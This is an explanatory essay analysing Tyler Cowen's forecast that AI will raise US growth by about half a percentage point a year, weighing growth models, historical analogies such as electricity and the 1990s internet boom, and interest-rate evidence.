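# Tyler Cowen's forecast that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth

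## What Cowen predicts, and how the estimate arose

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. He used to write columns for Bloomberg and now writes them for The Free Press, an online magazine. He expects AI to become extremely capable but to raise US economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% a year, because people, institutions and regulation adapt slowly.

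The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in real GDP, which is an economy's output adjusted for inflation. An increase of half a percentage point would, for example, raise growth from 2% to 2.5%. Other people in the debate expect much more. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Cowen, he opened by asking why AI would not bring "explosive" growth of 20% a year or higher. At 20%, an economy doubles in less than four years.

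### What half a point amounts to

Growth compounds, since each year's increase builds on the one before. At 2% an economy doubles in 35 years, and at 2.5% it doubles in 28. Starting both economies at 100 gives:

| Years | Output at 2% | Output at 2.5% | Lead of the faster economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 102.5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 122 | 128 | 5% |
| 30 | 181 | 210 | 16% |
| 50 | 269 | 344 | 28% |

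Cowen told Patel that over 30 to 40 years such a boost would "transform the entire world", while in any given year "we won't so much notice it". His example was a drug that would have taken 20 years to arrive and now takes 10, but still has to go through the same system of clinical trials and regulation at the end.

Cowen's claim that the extra growth would go unnoticed is easy to accept, because US growth often moves by more than half a point from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to technology. Even statisticians would have trouble detecting it. Suppose growth typically strays from its average by two points in a year. An average over *n* years then has a standard error of 2/√*n* points, and a half-point rise reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors only after about 64 years. This makes the forecast hard to test. A few years of 20% growth would refute it, but growth data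 alone will not soon distinguish 2.5% from 2.2% or 3%.

The table alone does not justify the word "transform". An economy 16% larger than it would otherwise have been is richer, but hardly a different world, and nobody will ever see the slower economy to compare. Cowen's case relies on benefits that output statistics measure poorly. In an interview for Strange Loop, a podcast by the AI company Sana (Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*), he gave the example of a cure for pancreatic cancer. The price of the cure falls from infinity to some finite sum, and there is no good way to turn that into a growth rate. He therefore expects people to look back after 30 years and marvel, even though each year's growth figure looked fairly ordinary. His forecast is about measured output, so someone could accept it and still think AI is the most important development of the century.

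### From a range to a single number

Cowen gave an early version of the estimate in an August 2023 Bloomberg column. According to the fuller text at Advisor Perspectives, he was responding to analysts who thought AI might raise US growth to 30% a year. His "best guess", and he stressed the word "guess", was a boost of one-quarter to one-half of a percentage point. He put this in dollars in an excerpt posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *The economic impact of AI*. US income per person was then approaching $80,000. Fifty years of 2% growth would raise it to almost $215,000, and fifty years of 2.5% growth would raise it to almost $275,000.

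Cowen supported his guess with two comparisons. The first was Britain's Industrial Revolution, which changed living standards more than any other event. Annual growth was about 0.6% between 1760 and 1780 and about 2.4% in the strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. It was revolutionary because growth continued for decades. The second was the enormous amount of talent that joined the world economy as Korea, China and India developed. US growth did not visibly speed up in response, and was higher in the 1960s than it has been recently. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how fast the US would have grown without that talent. Both comparisons are reasons to expect a small effect from AI, but neither produces a specific figure of a quarter or half a percentage point.

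Cowen also cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to a world economy of about $100 trillion. An extra half point of growth a year would produce a gain of about 4.4% in about nine years, so the two estimates are at least roughly consistent.

At the low end of the range, an extra quarter point a year would leave the economy 13% larger after 50 years than it would otherwise be, less than half the gain from the extra half point at the high end. By the time of the interview with Patel, held at the Progress Conference 2024 in Berkeley and released on 9 January 2025, Cowen had dropped the low end and expected "something like half a percentage point a year". He gave no reason for the change, but he did say that AI had progressed faster than he expected, which may have been part of the reason.

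A few weeks later, Cowen (2025) set out his whole position in a blog post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He called the half point "very much a guess" and added that he had so far seen no evidence against it. Most of the post concerns mechanisms, such as the tendency of slow-improving sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. On the number itself, he argued that growth in North America has stayed remarkably close to 2% through wars, a depression and complete changes of technology. He did not claim he could explain this, and he advised anyone who could not explain it to distrust forecasts very far from 2%.

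Conversable Economist (2026) plots US income per person since 1870 against a line rising 2% a year, which usefully illustrates the baseline Cowen has in mind. The baseline is somewhat ambiguous, though, because Cowen moves between income per person and total output, which has grown faster over the long run because the population grew too. He also told Sana's founder, Joel Hellermark, that US growth in the late 19th and early 20th centuries often seems to have been below 1%, while warning that the figures are poor. A long record near 2% is a much better argument against 20% growth than for choosing 2.5% over 3%.

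In the same conversation, Cowen gave the closest thing to an empirical source for the half-point estimate. He recalled that better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998, so a gain of that size is known to be possible. He granted that AI is far better than anything businesses had then, but still expected about the same boost because he thought the limit was human adoption, not the quality of the technology.

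His figure has barely moved since. Cowen again forecast a rise from 2% to 2.5% in a keynote at Sana's AI summit in New York on 21 May 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Fortune). He used the same numbers with Hellermark that year, and they appear to be his latest. His column of 1 December, *AI is about to expose you* (Cowen, 2026), is instead about what people's use of AI reveals about their character. AI models improved enormously between the Berkeley interview and the New York keynote. The steady estimate is consistent with Cowen's reasoning, since he doesn't think the quality of models is what limits growth, so progress in AI, however fast, will not by itself change his mind.

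### Optimism about the technology

In the February 2025 post, Cowen wrote that his optimism about AI models matches a weighted average of what people in the field tell him, and that none of his reasons depends on doubting the models. He sides with the experts in each area. He told Patel that most economists and social scientists are "blind and asleep" to the promise of strong AI, and that he trusts the AI researchers on this. But he thinks those researchers are "basically totally wrong" about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and there he trusts the people who study it.

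His Free Press column of 8 February 2026 illustrates the optimistic half of his view. In *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History*, Cowen (2026) hailed the release three days earlier of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, because AI had done much of the programming behind them. He disclosed there that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, a tie unlikely to bias him toward a low forecast. In a passage he posted on Marginal Revolution, in *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), he noted that OpenAI had gone from one Codex release to a much stronger one in less than two months, when gaps of six months or a year had been common. If each model helps to build the next, he suggested, updates might soon come monthly, and the pace of improvement might rise five- to tenfold.

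Cowen listed several things that slow AI development: the models still need human guidance to improve themselves, a legal department may have to approve each release, and safety testing, energy and computing power all take time or money. But he does not expect these to stop the advance. When a friend asked in the summer of 2026 what could halt AI or slow it significantly, Cowen answered, "Not much." He accepted that there might be an AI bubble, but thought the foundations of the technology would survive one, as the leading internet companies survived the dot-com crash.

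Cowen has also made large predictions about what AI will do. He told Sana's Hellermark that within about 40 years medicine will "basically cure everything that kills people". He also expected AI to solve many of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, but asked what anyone would do with the solutions. He thought they would not raise living standards much until people turned them into products, which depends on testing, law and public trust.

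The two kinds of expertise may not separate as neatly as Cowen's rule requires. People who study diffusion have studied technologies that could not help with their own adoption. If AI becomes as capable as its builders expect, it might redesign workflows, train staff and prepare the documents that regulators want. Patel made a similar argument, suggesting that AI would write the best reports the US drug regulator had ever seen. Hellermark asked whether the systems could solve their own bottlenecks. Cowen replied that some sectors will run with only AI in the loop, but that most of the economy will not for the next 20 or 30 years. The forecast depends heavily on that judgment about timing, and expertise in AI gives no special authority on it because it is a judgment about humans.

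### Why the half point matters for the public debt

Cowen does not regard 2.5% growth as disappointing. In the 2023 column he already thought the extra growth could make the difference between an easy path and "a looming fiscal crisis and big tax increases". By 2026 this had become a main theme. The official description of the May keynote, quoted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), presents AI as "plan A" for stabilizing the public debt. According to Lichtenberg, Cowen told the audience that with 2.5% growth the $39 trillion US debt would converge to a manageable level, but that without it the debt might explode and make the country "the next Greece".

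Standard arithmetic on the ratio of debt to yearly output shows when this works. Let *g* be the growth rate, *r* the interest rate the government pays after inflation, and *p* the primary deficit (the yearly deficit before interest) as a share of output. If *g* exceeds *r*, the ratio settles near *p*/(*g* − *r*). If *r* exceeds *g* and the primary deficit persists, the ratio rises without limit.

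With a primary deficit of 1% of output and a real interest rate of 1.5%, raising growth from 2% to 2.5% halves the level at which the debt settles, from about two years' output to about one. If the real interest rate is 2.25% instead, the debt grows without limit at 2% growth and converges at 2.5%. This is exactly the contrast Cowen draws, but the debt converges to about four years' output, which few people would call manageable.

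So the claim holds only for some interest rates and deficits. Faster growth would also help by raising tax revenue and shrinking *p*. But people who expect to be richer tend to save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates. If *r* rose by the same half point, that would cancel the gain in the formula. Cowen is also less sure about the danger than the reference to Greece suggests. He told Sana's Hellermark that in the early 1990s he would not have believed the US could carry this much debt without a crisis, and that he still finds it surprising.

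### What would change the estimate

Hellermark asked what would make Cowen raise his estimate from half a point to two points or more. Cowen answered that if he saw highly inefficient institutions rushing to build AI into their work, "I would update my estimates immediately." He thought this was logically possible but highly unlikely. He was referring to government, nonprofits, much of higher education and the worst parts of health care, which he put at 40% to 50% of the US economy. He thought that in many cases startups will have to displace these institutions, which can take a generation.

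Whether universities and hospitals are reorganizing around AI is a more useful test than the growth rate, because anyone can observe it long before 64 years of output data come in. But Cowen did not say how much adoption would count.

Sluggish institutions alone don't account for the half-point estimate either. If they make up half the economy and gain nothing from AI, the other half has to grow at 3% instead of 2% for total growth to reach 2.5%. That is a small improvement for a technology Cowen rates so highly. If the other half grew at 10%, the whole economy would at first grow at 6%. The forecast therefore requires something to hold back willing adopters as well. Outside coding and a few other fields, Cowen expects even eager users of AI to depend on people, experiments and energy supplies that improve far more slowly than the models.

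## The economic theory: why more intelligence may add little growth

Cowen's case draws on a few ideas that economists developed long before AI was useful, all about what happens when one part of an economy improves much faster than the parts it has to work with.

### Cost disease

William Baumol and William Bowen described the cost disease in the 1960s, using live music as their example. Performing a string quartet takes the same four players and the same half hour as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or people would stop becoming musicians, so concerts get more expensive as factories get more efficient. Haircuts, nursing and teaching follow the same pattern. People keep buying them, so these sectors take a growing share of spending, and total growth depends more and more on the parts of the economy that improve least.

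Cowen gave Patel rough figures for the slow part of the US economy: about 18% for government consumption, almost 20% for health care, 6% or 7% for education, and an unknown amount for nonprofits. He put the total at half. That is probably a little high, since public schools count as both government and education, and many hospitals count as both health care and nonprofits.

To see what a slow half does to growth, suppose that it grows 1% a year and the other half 3%, for a total of 2%. Getting the total to 2.5% takes 4% growth in the fast half, and getting it to 20% takes 39%. Even that works only at first, because spending shifts. Suppose that whenever the fast half doubles its output relative to the slow half, its relative price falls to a quarter. Spending on it then halves relative to spending on the slow half, and total growth fades:

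| Growth of the fast half | Total growth at first | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 4% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| 39% | 20% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

This is a good reason to doubt that a boom in a few sectors could produce 20% growth for long, but it doesn't support a steady half point either. The gap between the first two rows shrinks from 0.5 points to about 0.2, so for Cowen's boost to last, AI has to keep spreading into the slow sectors or keep speeding up the fast ones. US growth hasn't faded over the long run the way growth in the first row does, presumably because some slow sectors eventually improved and new fast ones appeared.

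Computers are a real example of the shift in spending. In *Chad Jones* (2025), a talk published by the San Francisco Fed, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones noted that the share of GDP going to computers had fallen from 3% to 2% over 25 years. Computers had spread everywhere, but their price had fallen faster than their use had grown.

The price rule in the illustration is an assumption, however, and Coey (2025) objected that a fast sector can learn to make substitutes for what the slow one sells. As the slow sector's prices rise, so does the potential profit from making substitutes. Recordings became a substitute for live string quartet performances, and an AI tutor might become one for some teaching.

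Patel objected that the cost disease depends on workers being scarce. A barber's pay rises because the barber could work somewhere else. If AI can supply every barbershop and restaurant with a thousand times the workers, no sector has to stay slow. This objection seems right about the original cost disease, at least once robots can cut hair. Cowen answered with a more general claim.

### Scarce complements

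Cowen gave Patel the example of production with five inputs. If intelligence becomes abundant, the other four limit output, and each further unit of intelligence is worth less. In his February 2025 post, he imagined AI that produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs. Until the US regulator changes, the rate of drug approval would be the limit, and the extra ideas would have to wait.

The example is slightly oversimplified. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so companies with ten times as many ideas could send only the best to trial, and more of those drugs would succeed without any reform. But better selection can't raise the success rate above 100%, and it doesn't shorten a five-year trial.

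Cowen's other complements include energy, law, and workers who hate AI. Physical experiments are another. According to New Savanna's description of his May 2026 keynote, he expects running experiments and gathering data for AI to become two big new kinds of job. He also expects much more public opposition once AI visibly changes the world, mostly from people who raised their children for a different world, but he had no prediction of how that fight would go.

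These limits differ in how easily money removes them. If energy were the binding constraint, companies would be building power stations as fast as they could, and that construction would count as growth. But nobody can simply pay to make courts faster or voters more receptive. Cowen's best example of a limit that money can't easily remove is that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

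### The O-ring model and the value of IQ

The O-ring model is an extreme case of the same idea. According to Conversable Economist, Michael Kremer developed it partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings leaked in the cold. In Kremer's model, a product takes many steps, and its value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can spoil the product even if the others are done well.

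Cowen uses a stricter version, in which a team performs only as well as its worst member. In basketball, for example, opponents can keep giving the ball to whichever player your worst defender is guarding. He argues that people will soon be the worst performers in most teams of people and AI. Models will keep getting smarter, but most of the extra intelligence will be wasted wherever they have to work with humans.

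Kremer's original version allows larger gains from AI. If a job has ten steps, each done at 90% quality, the qualities multiply to give 35% of the best possible result. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly and a person still does the tenth at 90%, the result is 90%, which is 2.6 times as good. After that, improving the AI adds nothing. Kremer's model therefore fits Cowen's view that better AI models won't change his estimate much, but it allows a large gain before that point.

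Cowen also argues that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that adding intelligence doesn't raise productivity dramatically. He told Patel that the returns to IQ were "amazingly low". He thinks very successful people have a rare combination of eight or nine strengths, of which IQ is only one. Patel replied that AI would have the other traits too, such as working conscientiously around the clock. Cowen agreed that AI would be smart and conscientious, but didn't change his forecast of half a percentage point.

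The argument from wages is one of Cowen's weaker ones. He cited no wage studies for it in either place, and wages are a poor measure of what intelligence is worth to everyone else. Someone who discovers a drug that a billion people take will receive a tiny part of its value. We also can't learn much from differences in pay among humans about workers that a company can copy a million times. Cowen answers doubts about superhuman intelligence with the O-ring model again, so the wage evidence adds little of its own.

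### How much bottlenecks explain on their own

A simple formula helps to separate bottlenecks from slow adoption. Suppose that a share *s* of all work becomes *A* times faster, that the rest doesn't change, and that people freed from the faster work move to the rest. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*A*). Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If *A* is unlimited, the factor is 1/(1 − *s*), and spreading the gain over 30 years gives:

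| Share of work automated | Rise in output | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16% | 0.5 points |
| 33% | 50% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 100% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 900% | 8 points |

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives an example that matches the third row. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double. That is small for a hundredfold improvement, but still more than four times Cowen's boost.

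Cowen's half point corresponds to automating about 14% of work in 30 years. If the slow institutions are half the economy and automate nothing, the other half has to automate only 28% of its work. Under this formula, his forecast depends heavily on slow adoption, even outside those institutions.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a formula that can give a smaller gain than the table. If AI does a share *s* of GDP with infinite productivity, GDP is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The result matches the table at σ = 0.5, but Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. At that value, if AI did all cognitive work this way, a third of GDP, then GDP would rise by only 18%, or about 0.55 points a year over 30 years. This is close to Cowen's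 forecast, even though it doesn't assume that anyone is slow to adopt AI.

But their calculation keeps the output of every other task fixed, so the office workers whom AI replaces add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the current workers, with no extra machines, the gain on the same assumptions would be about 48%, or 1.3 points a year. So bottlenecks alone limit the gain to Cowen's half point only if displaced workers find little useful to do. That might be true of a 50-year-old accountant retraining as an electrician, but it is much less likely over 30 years, as new people choose their careers.

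### More minds, more ideas

This arithmetic leaves out new inventions, which are the usual reason for expecting AI to add more growth. Jones explained the reasoning in the San Francisco Fed talk. A million workers need a million computers, but one new idea, such as a vaccine design, can help any number of people at once. Living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas, and ideas come from people looking for them. In the long run, income per person grows faster when the number of people looking for ideas grows faster.

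Patel pointed out that a tenfold increase in population produces explosive growth in Jones's model, and asked why billions of AI workers wouldn't do the same. Cowen answered that the model is "far too much a one-factor model". He said the effective population of the world economy has risen enormously, yet most fields became less innovative until a few years ago. His counterexample was Renaissance Florence, which had perhaps 60,000 people. Patel then asked whether a world with a tenth of the people could have today's economy. Cowen said no, but thought that although losing people can destroy an economy, adding them doesn't help in proportion.

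*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), raises a similar complication. The economy has already added a great many researchers. Jones's answer is that ideas get harder to find, so it may have taken more and more researchers just to keep growth at 2%. If so, the record Cowen cites is what Jones's model predicts. Faster growth would then depend on whether AI adds researchers faster than ideas get harder to find, and the example of Florence doesn't help much in judging that. Cowen also cited Jones to Patel as an expert on growth who wasn't predicting extremely rapid growth. It is awkward for Cowen to rely on Jones while rejecting his model, although Jones's caution comes mostly from bottlenecks, on which the two agree.

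Patel's other example was China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of around $200 a head. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting technology that already exists, but the US has nobody to copy. Patel answered that we may look just as poor to our descendants. His answer has some merit. If AI produced good designs faster than firms could use them, rich countries would have a backlog to catch up on, as China did. China also showed that people can build factories, power stations and cities fast enough to support such growth. American voters and courts might not allow that much building, and Cowen's pessimism on this point seems reasonable.

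### The case for explosive growth

Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, explains the underlying model. Output depends on capital, labor and ideas. Doubling capital and labor should double output, because you could build a second copy of every factory and staff it. Both copies can use the same ideas, so doubling ideas as well more than doubles output. Growth normally doesn't keep accelerating, because a richer society can buy more machines but not more people. If AI and robots do all the work, growth can keep accelerating, because more output pays for more AI workers, some of which do research, and their discoveries raise output again. Jones and Tonetti list several papers that find explosive growth possible when AI automates both production and research, including one from 2023 by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI.

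With full automation, output is *B* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *B* is what each dollar of machines produces in a year. If society invests a share *i* of output and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at *iB* − *d*. Jones and Tonetti set *i* at 20% and *d* at 5%, and start with machines worth 2.5 years of output, which makes *B* 0.4 and growth 3%. If *B* doubles, growth is 11%, and at a *B* of 1.25 it is 20%. Even with full automation, then, growth is explosive only if the machines earn back their cost quickly, in less than a year for 20% growth. If AI research keeps raising *B*, growth keeps rising too.

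Cowen rejects the premise that humans will soon be out of the loop. In his February 2025 post, he also compared AI to Star Trek technology that has fallen into our backyard, and wrote that standard growth models won't reliably predict how long it will take to fit it in with everything else people do. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who uses economics to predict 2.5% growth.

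### Weak links: a slow start, then perhaps an explosion

Jones calls the remaining bottlenecks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth may well accelerate, but only after machines take over the vast majority of these links. The model he built with Tonetti quantifies this. In the model, research makes machines better at each task, firms switch a task from people to machines once machines are cheaper, and the extra output pays for more research.

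Past growth came largely from this switching, according to Jones and Tonetti. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then (beyond what extra labor and capital explain) would have disappeared. They then simulate two futures:

- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth climbs from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
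- If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

In slides for a May 2026 talk with the same title as his essay, Jones put growth in the faster scenario at 13% by 2040. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner.

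The slower scenario is close to Cowen's forecast. An extra half point a year from 2026 would make the economy about 18% larger by 2060. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) excerpted a draft in February that put the scenario's gain at 19%, and a March revision lowered it to 13%. But growth in the model keeps rising past 2.5% a year. In the main version of even this slow scenario, the share of tasks that need people gradually shrinks toward zero, and growth eventually approaches 19% a year. Weak links delay the acceleration for generations but don't prevent it. Growth falls back only if people remain essential for some tasks forever, in which case it falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

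Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. This estimate is fragile because they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum falls to 0.1 points.

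Coey's deeper objection, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), is that the model has research improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas in reality the profits from fixing a bottleneck would draw researchers to it. The model also leaves out digital workers that companies could add by buying more computing power. Changing these two features would probably speed up the predicted growth, though Coey concedes that suggesting changes is much easier than building the model. Jones has since joined Anthropic while on leave from his university, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. The job may give him a reason to predict faster growth, but the slow scenario shows no sign of that, and he and Tonetti published it before he moved.

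### Bottlenecks without 2.5%

Someone can accept all of these obstacles without accepting Cowen's number. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI but still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Imas also has a tie to the AI industry, having joined Google on leave from his university.

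They point out that standard theory permits explosive growth, but only if several conditions all hold. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated, which the cost disease could prevent. Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value, and it has to automate research well enough for technological progress to accelerate sharply. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

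Yet Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline than double digits, though they stress that it is not a forecast. They suggest thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year. At Cowen's 2.5%, the economy would be 45% larger after 15 years, only about 8% larger than at the usual 2%. Growth could be that slow if most firms take decades to reorganize around AI, as factories did with electricity.

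## Evidence from past technologies, market prices and other forecasts

### Electricity

Cowen thinks electricity may be the best analogy for AI. In the Sana interview, he said electricity changed everything but took 40 years, largely because people and institutions were slow to adapt. In his February 2025 post, he added that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expect.

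The economic historian Paul David gave the standard explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts running through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners therefore packed the machines close to the engine, often on several floors. When electricity came, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came later, when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then build single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required a new building, and the old factories still ran well enough. In the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied only a little over half of the mechanical power in American factories.

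The gains from electricity were large once they arrived. Productivity growth in manufacturing sped up by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David linked roughly half of that to electric motors. If manufacturing was a quarter of the economy, those 2.5 points added about 0.6 points to productivity growth overall. That is close to Cowen's number, but it leaves out everything electricity did for homes, shops and offices. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculate that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched the electricity wave of the 1920s in Europe, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025).

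Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, and so far it has. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, cites US Census Bureau figures showing that about 18% of firms used AI by late 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In early 2024, OECD economists put the share of US firms using AI below 5%, though the two figures may not be fully comparable.

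But a firm counts as a user even if it has AI do very little. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of the economy's work, and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Much of this use also adds AI to jobs that haven't been redesigned, just as factories attached a big motor to the old shafts. In what Cowen calls "freelancing", a worker finishes a four-hour memo in ten minutes and keeps the rest of the time as leisure, which doesn't show up in output statistics. To get more out of AI, the employer has to redesign the job, and Cowen thinks telling a 40-year-old to relearn everything is about as hard as cutting their pay.

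Offices don't need new buildings to reorganize, so 40 years is probably too long for them. A faster spread would mean more growth per year, which is a problem for Cowen's number. If AI eventually makes the economy 22% larger than it would otherwise have been, it adds half a point a year to growth over 40 years, or a full point over 20. Cowen hasn't said how much faster than electricity he expects AI to spread, or how large he expects the total gain to be, so the analogy is a much better argument for delay than for any particular growth rate.

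### The internet boom

Cowen takes his half point from the late 1990s, a closer precedent. But the economist Diane Coyle wrote in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in those years, taking it to around 5%.

The gap comes mostly from differences in what is counted. Coyle links to *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), by the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, which covers computers, software and communications equipment in general, in a period when few American homes had broadband. Oliner and Sichel found that productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and they credited information technology with about two-thirds of the rise. Aghion and Bunel estimate that the digital wave added about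 0.8 points. Cowen's half point is therefore defensible but at the low end, which is slightly odd given that he thinks AI is much better than the software of 1998.

The internet's boost to growth in the 1990s was also short-lived, fading in the mid-2000s after about ten years. An extra half a point of growth a year for ten years makes an economy only 5% larger, whereas the transformation Cowen describes needs the boost to continue for 30 or 40 years. He would have to argue that AI will keep opening up new uses for much longer than the internet did. Both critics and enthusiasts seem to find that plausible, but the 1990s are no evidence for it.

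### Two percent growth

Cowen's broadest historical argument is that US growth has long stayed near 2%, which he admits he can't explain. Without an explanation, it is hard to know what this implies for AI. Taken literally, the record suggests no boost, since railways, electricity, cars and computers didn't permanently raise growth to 2.5%.

Coyle's article offers part of an explanation. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2% of the British economy, and printing 0.5%. A technology that succeeds becomes cheap and stops adding much to growth, and people move on to problems they haven't solved. If that is right, growth near 2% has depended on a series of inventions, and AI, as the next one, may partly sustain that rate rather than raise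 it.

One objection is that growth has accelerated once already, rising roughly tenfold with the Industrial Revolution (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*). Patel made this point to Cowen using the example of a farmer in 2000 BC, who would have had no reason from experience to expect modern growth.

Simple arithmetic supports Patel. Cowen's post goes back to 1600, but income per person can't have grown by 2% a year for that long. If it had, Americans in 1600 would have lived on about $17 a year, compared with about $80,000 today. Growth has therefore been steady for only about the last 150 years, and something caused that steady growth to begin.

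The Industrial Revolution gives little support to forecasts of 20% growth soon. In the British figures Cowen cites, growth rose by less than two percentage points over about 80 years. There is precedent for a larger acceleration than Cowen forecasts, but none for a country at the technological frontier accelerating to anything like 20%.

### Interest rates

Cowen also argues that market prices don't reflect an expectation of very rapid transformation, even though traders know about AI. Interest rates are a good test, because they should rise when people expect to be much richer and so save less and borrow more.

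Chow and colleagues begin with a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *ρ* measures how much people prefer having things sooner, and *σ* measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people would have less reason to save. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

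Rates have risen a lot since then. The usual measure is the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. It started 2026 at 1.94% and fell to 1.72% in late February, according to ConvexTrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). By early December it had reached 2.95%, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

If expected growth were the only cause, the increase since January would imply an extra percentage point of growth under the formula, twice the boost Cowen forecasts. But the increase could have other causes. The economist Tom Lawler compared three models, which mainly point to higher expected short-term rates, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Those rates depend on the Federal Reserve as well as on growth. Real Investment Advice, an investment firm's blog, attributes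 the increase to public worry about inflation after oil prices rose. Companies building data centers also compete for savings, which can raise rates whether or not the data centers pay off.

A real rate near 3% is strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect 20% growth in the next ten years, but much weaker evidence about whether they see it as a serious possibility. Suppose they expect 2% growth for a decade, and then come to believe there is a 10% chance of 20% growth throughout. With *σ* at 1, the ten-year rate rises by only about 0.9 points, because savings are worth most in the futures where people stay relatively poor. That is nearly as much as the actual rise in 2026. Interest rates alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a small chance of explosive growth from a moderate boost that everyone expects.

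In a passage from *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* posted on Cowen's blog, Decker (2025) argues that rates needn't rise at all, because growth brings better products as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something wonderful in 2040, people may want to save more, which pushes rates down. Chow and colleagues accept this exception for new goods. The exception is awkward for Cowen because his best examples of AI's benefits are new goods, such as a cure for pancreatic cancer. The more he is right about those, the less we can infer from low interest rates about how much AI will change.

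The bond market's reaction to AI is also puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

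In the simplest model, this means that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. The fall in expected growth is hard to believe, since 30 such releases would lower it by 1.5 points. Other possible explanations from Andrews and Farboodi are that the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save most of their income, or that AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Better government finances would fit Cowen's hope that AI will stabilize the public debt. Investors seem to take AI seriously, but they reacted in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues' formula implies for good news about growth.

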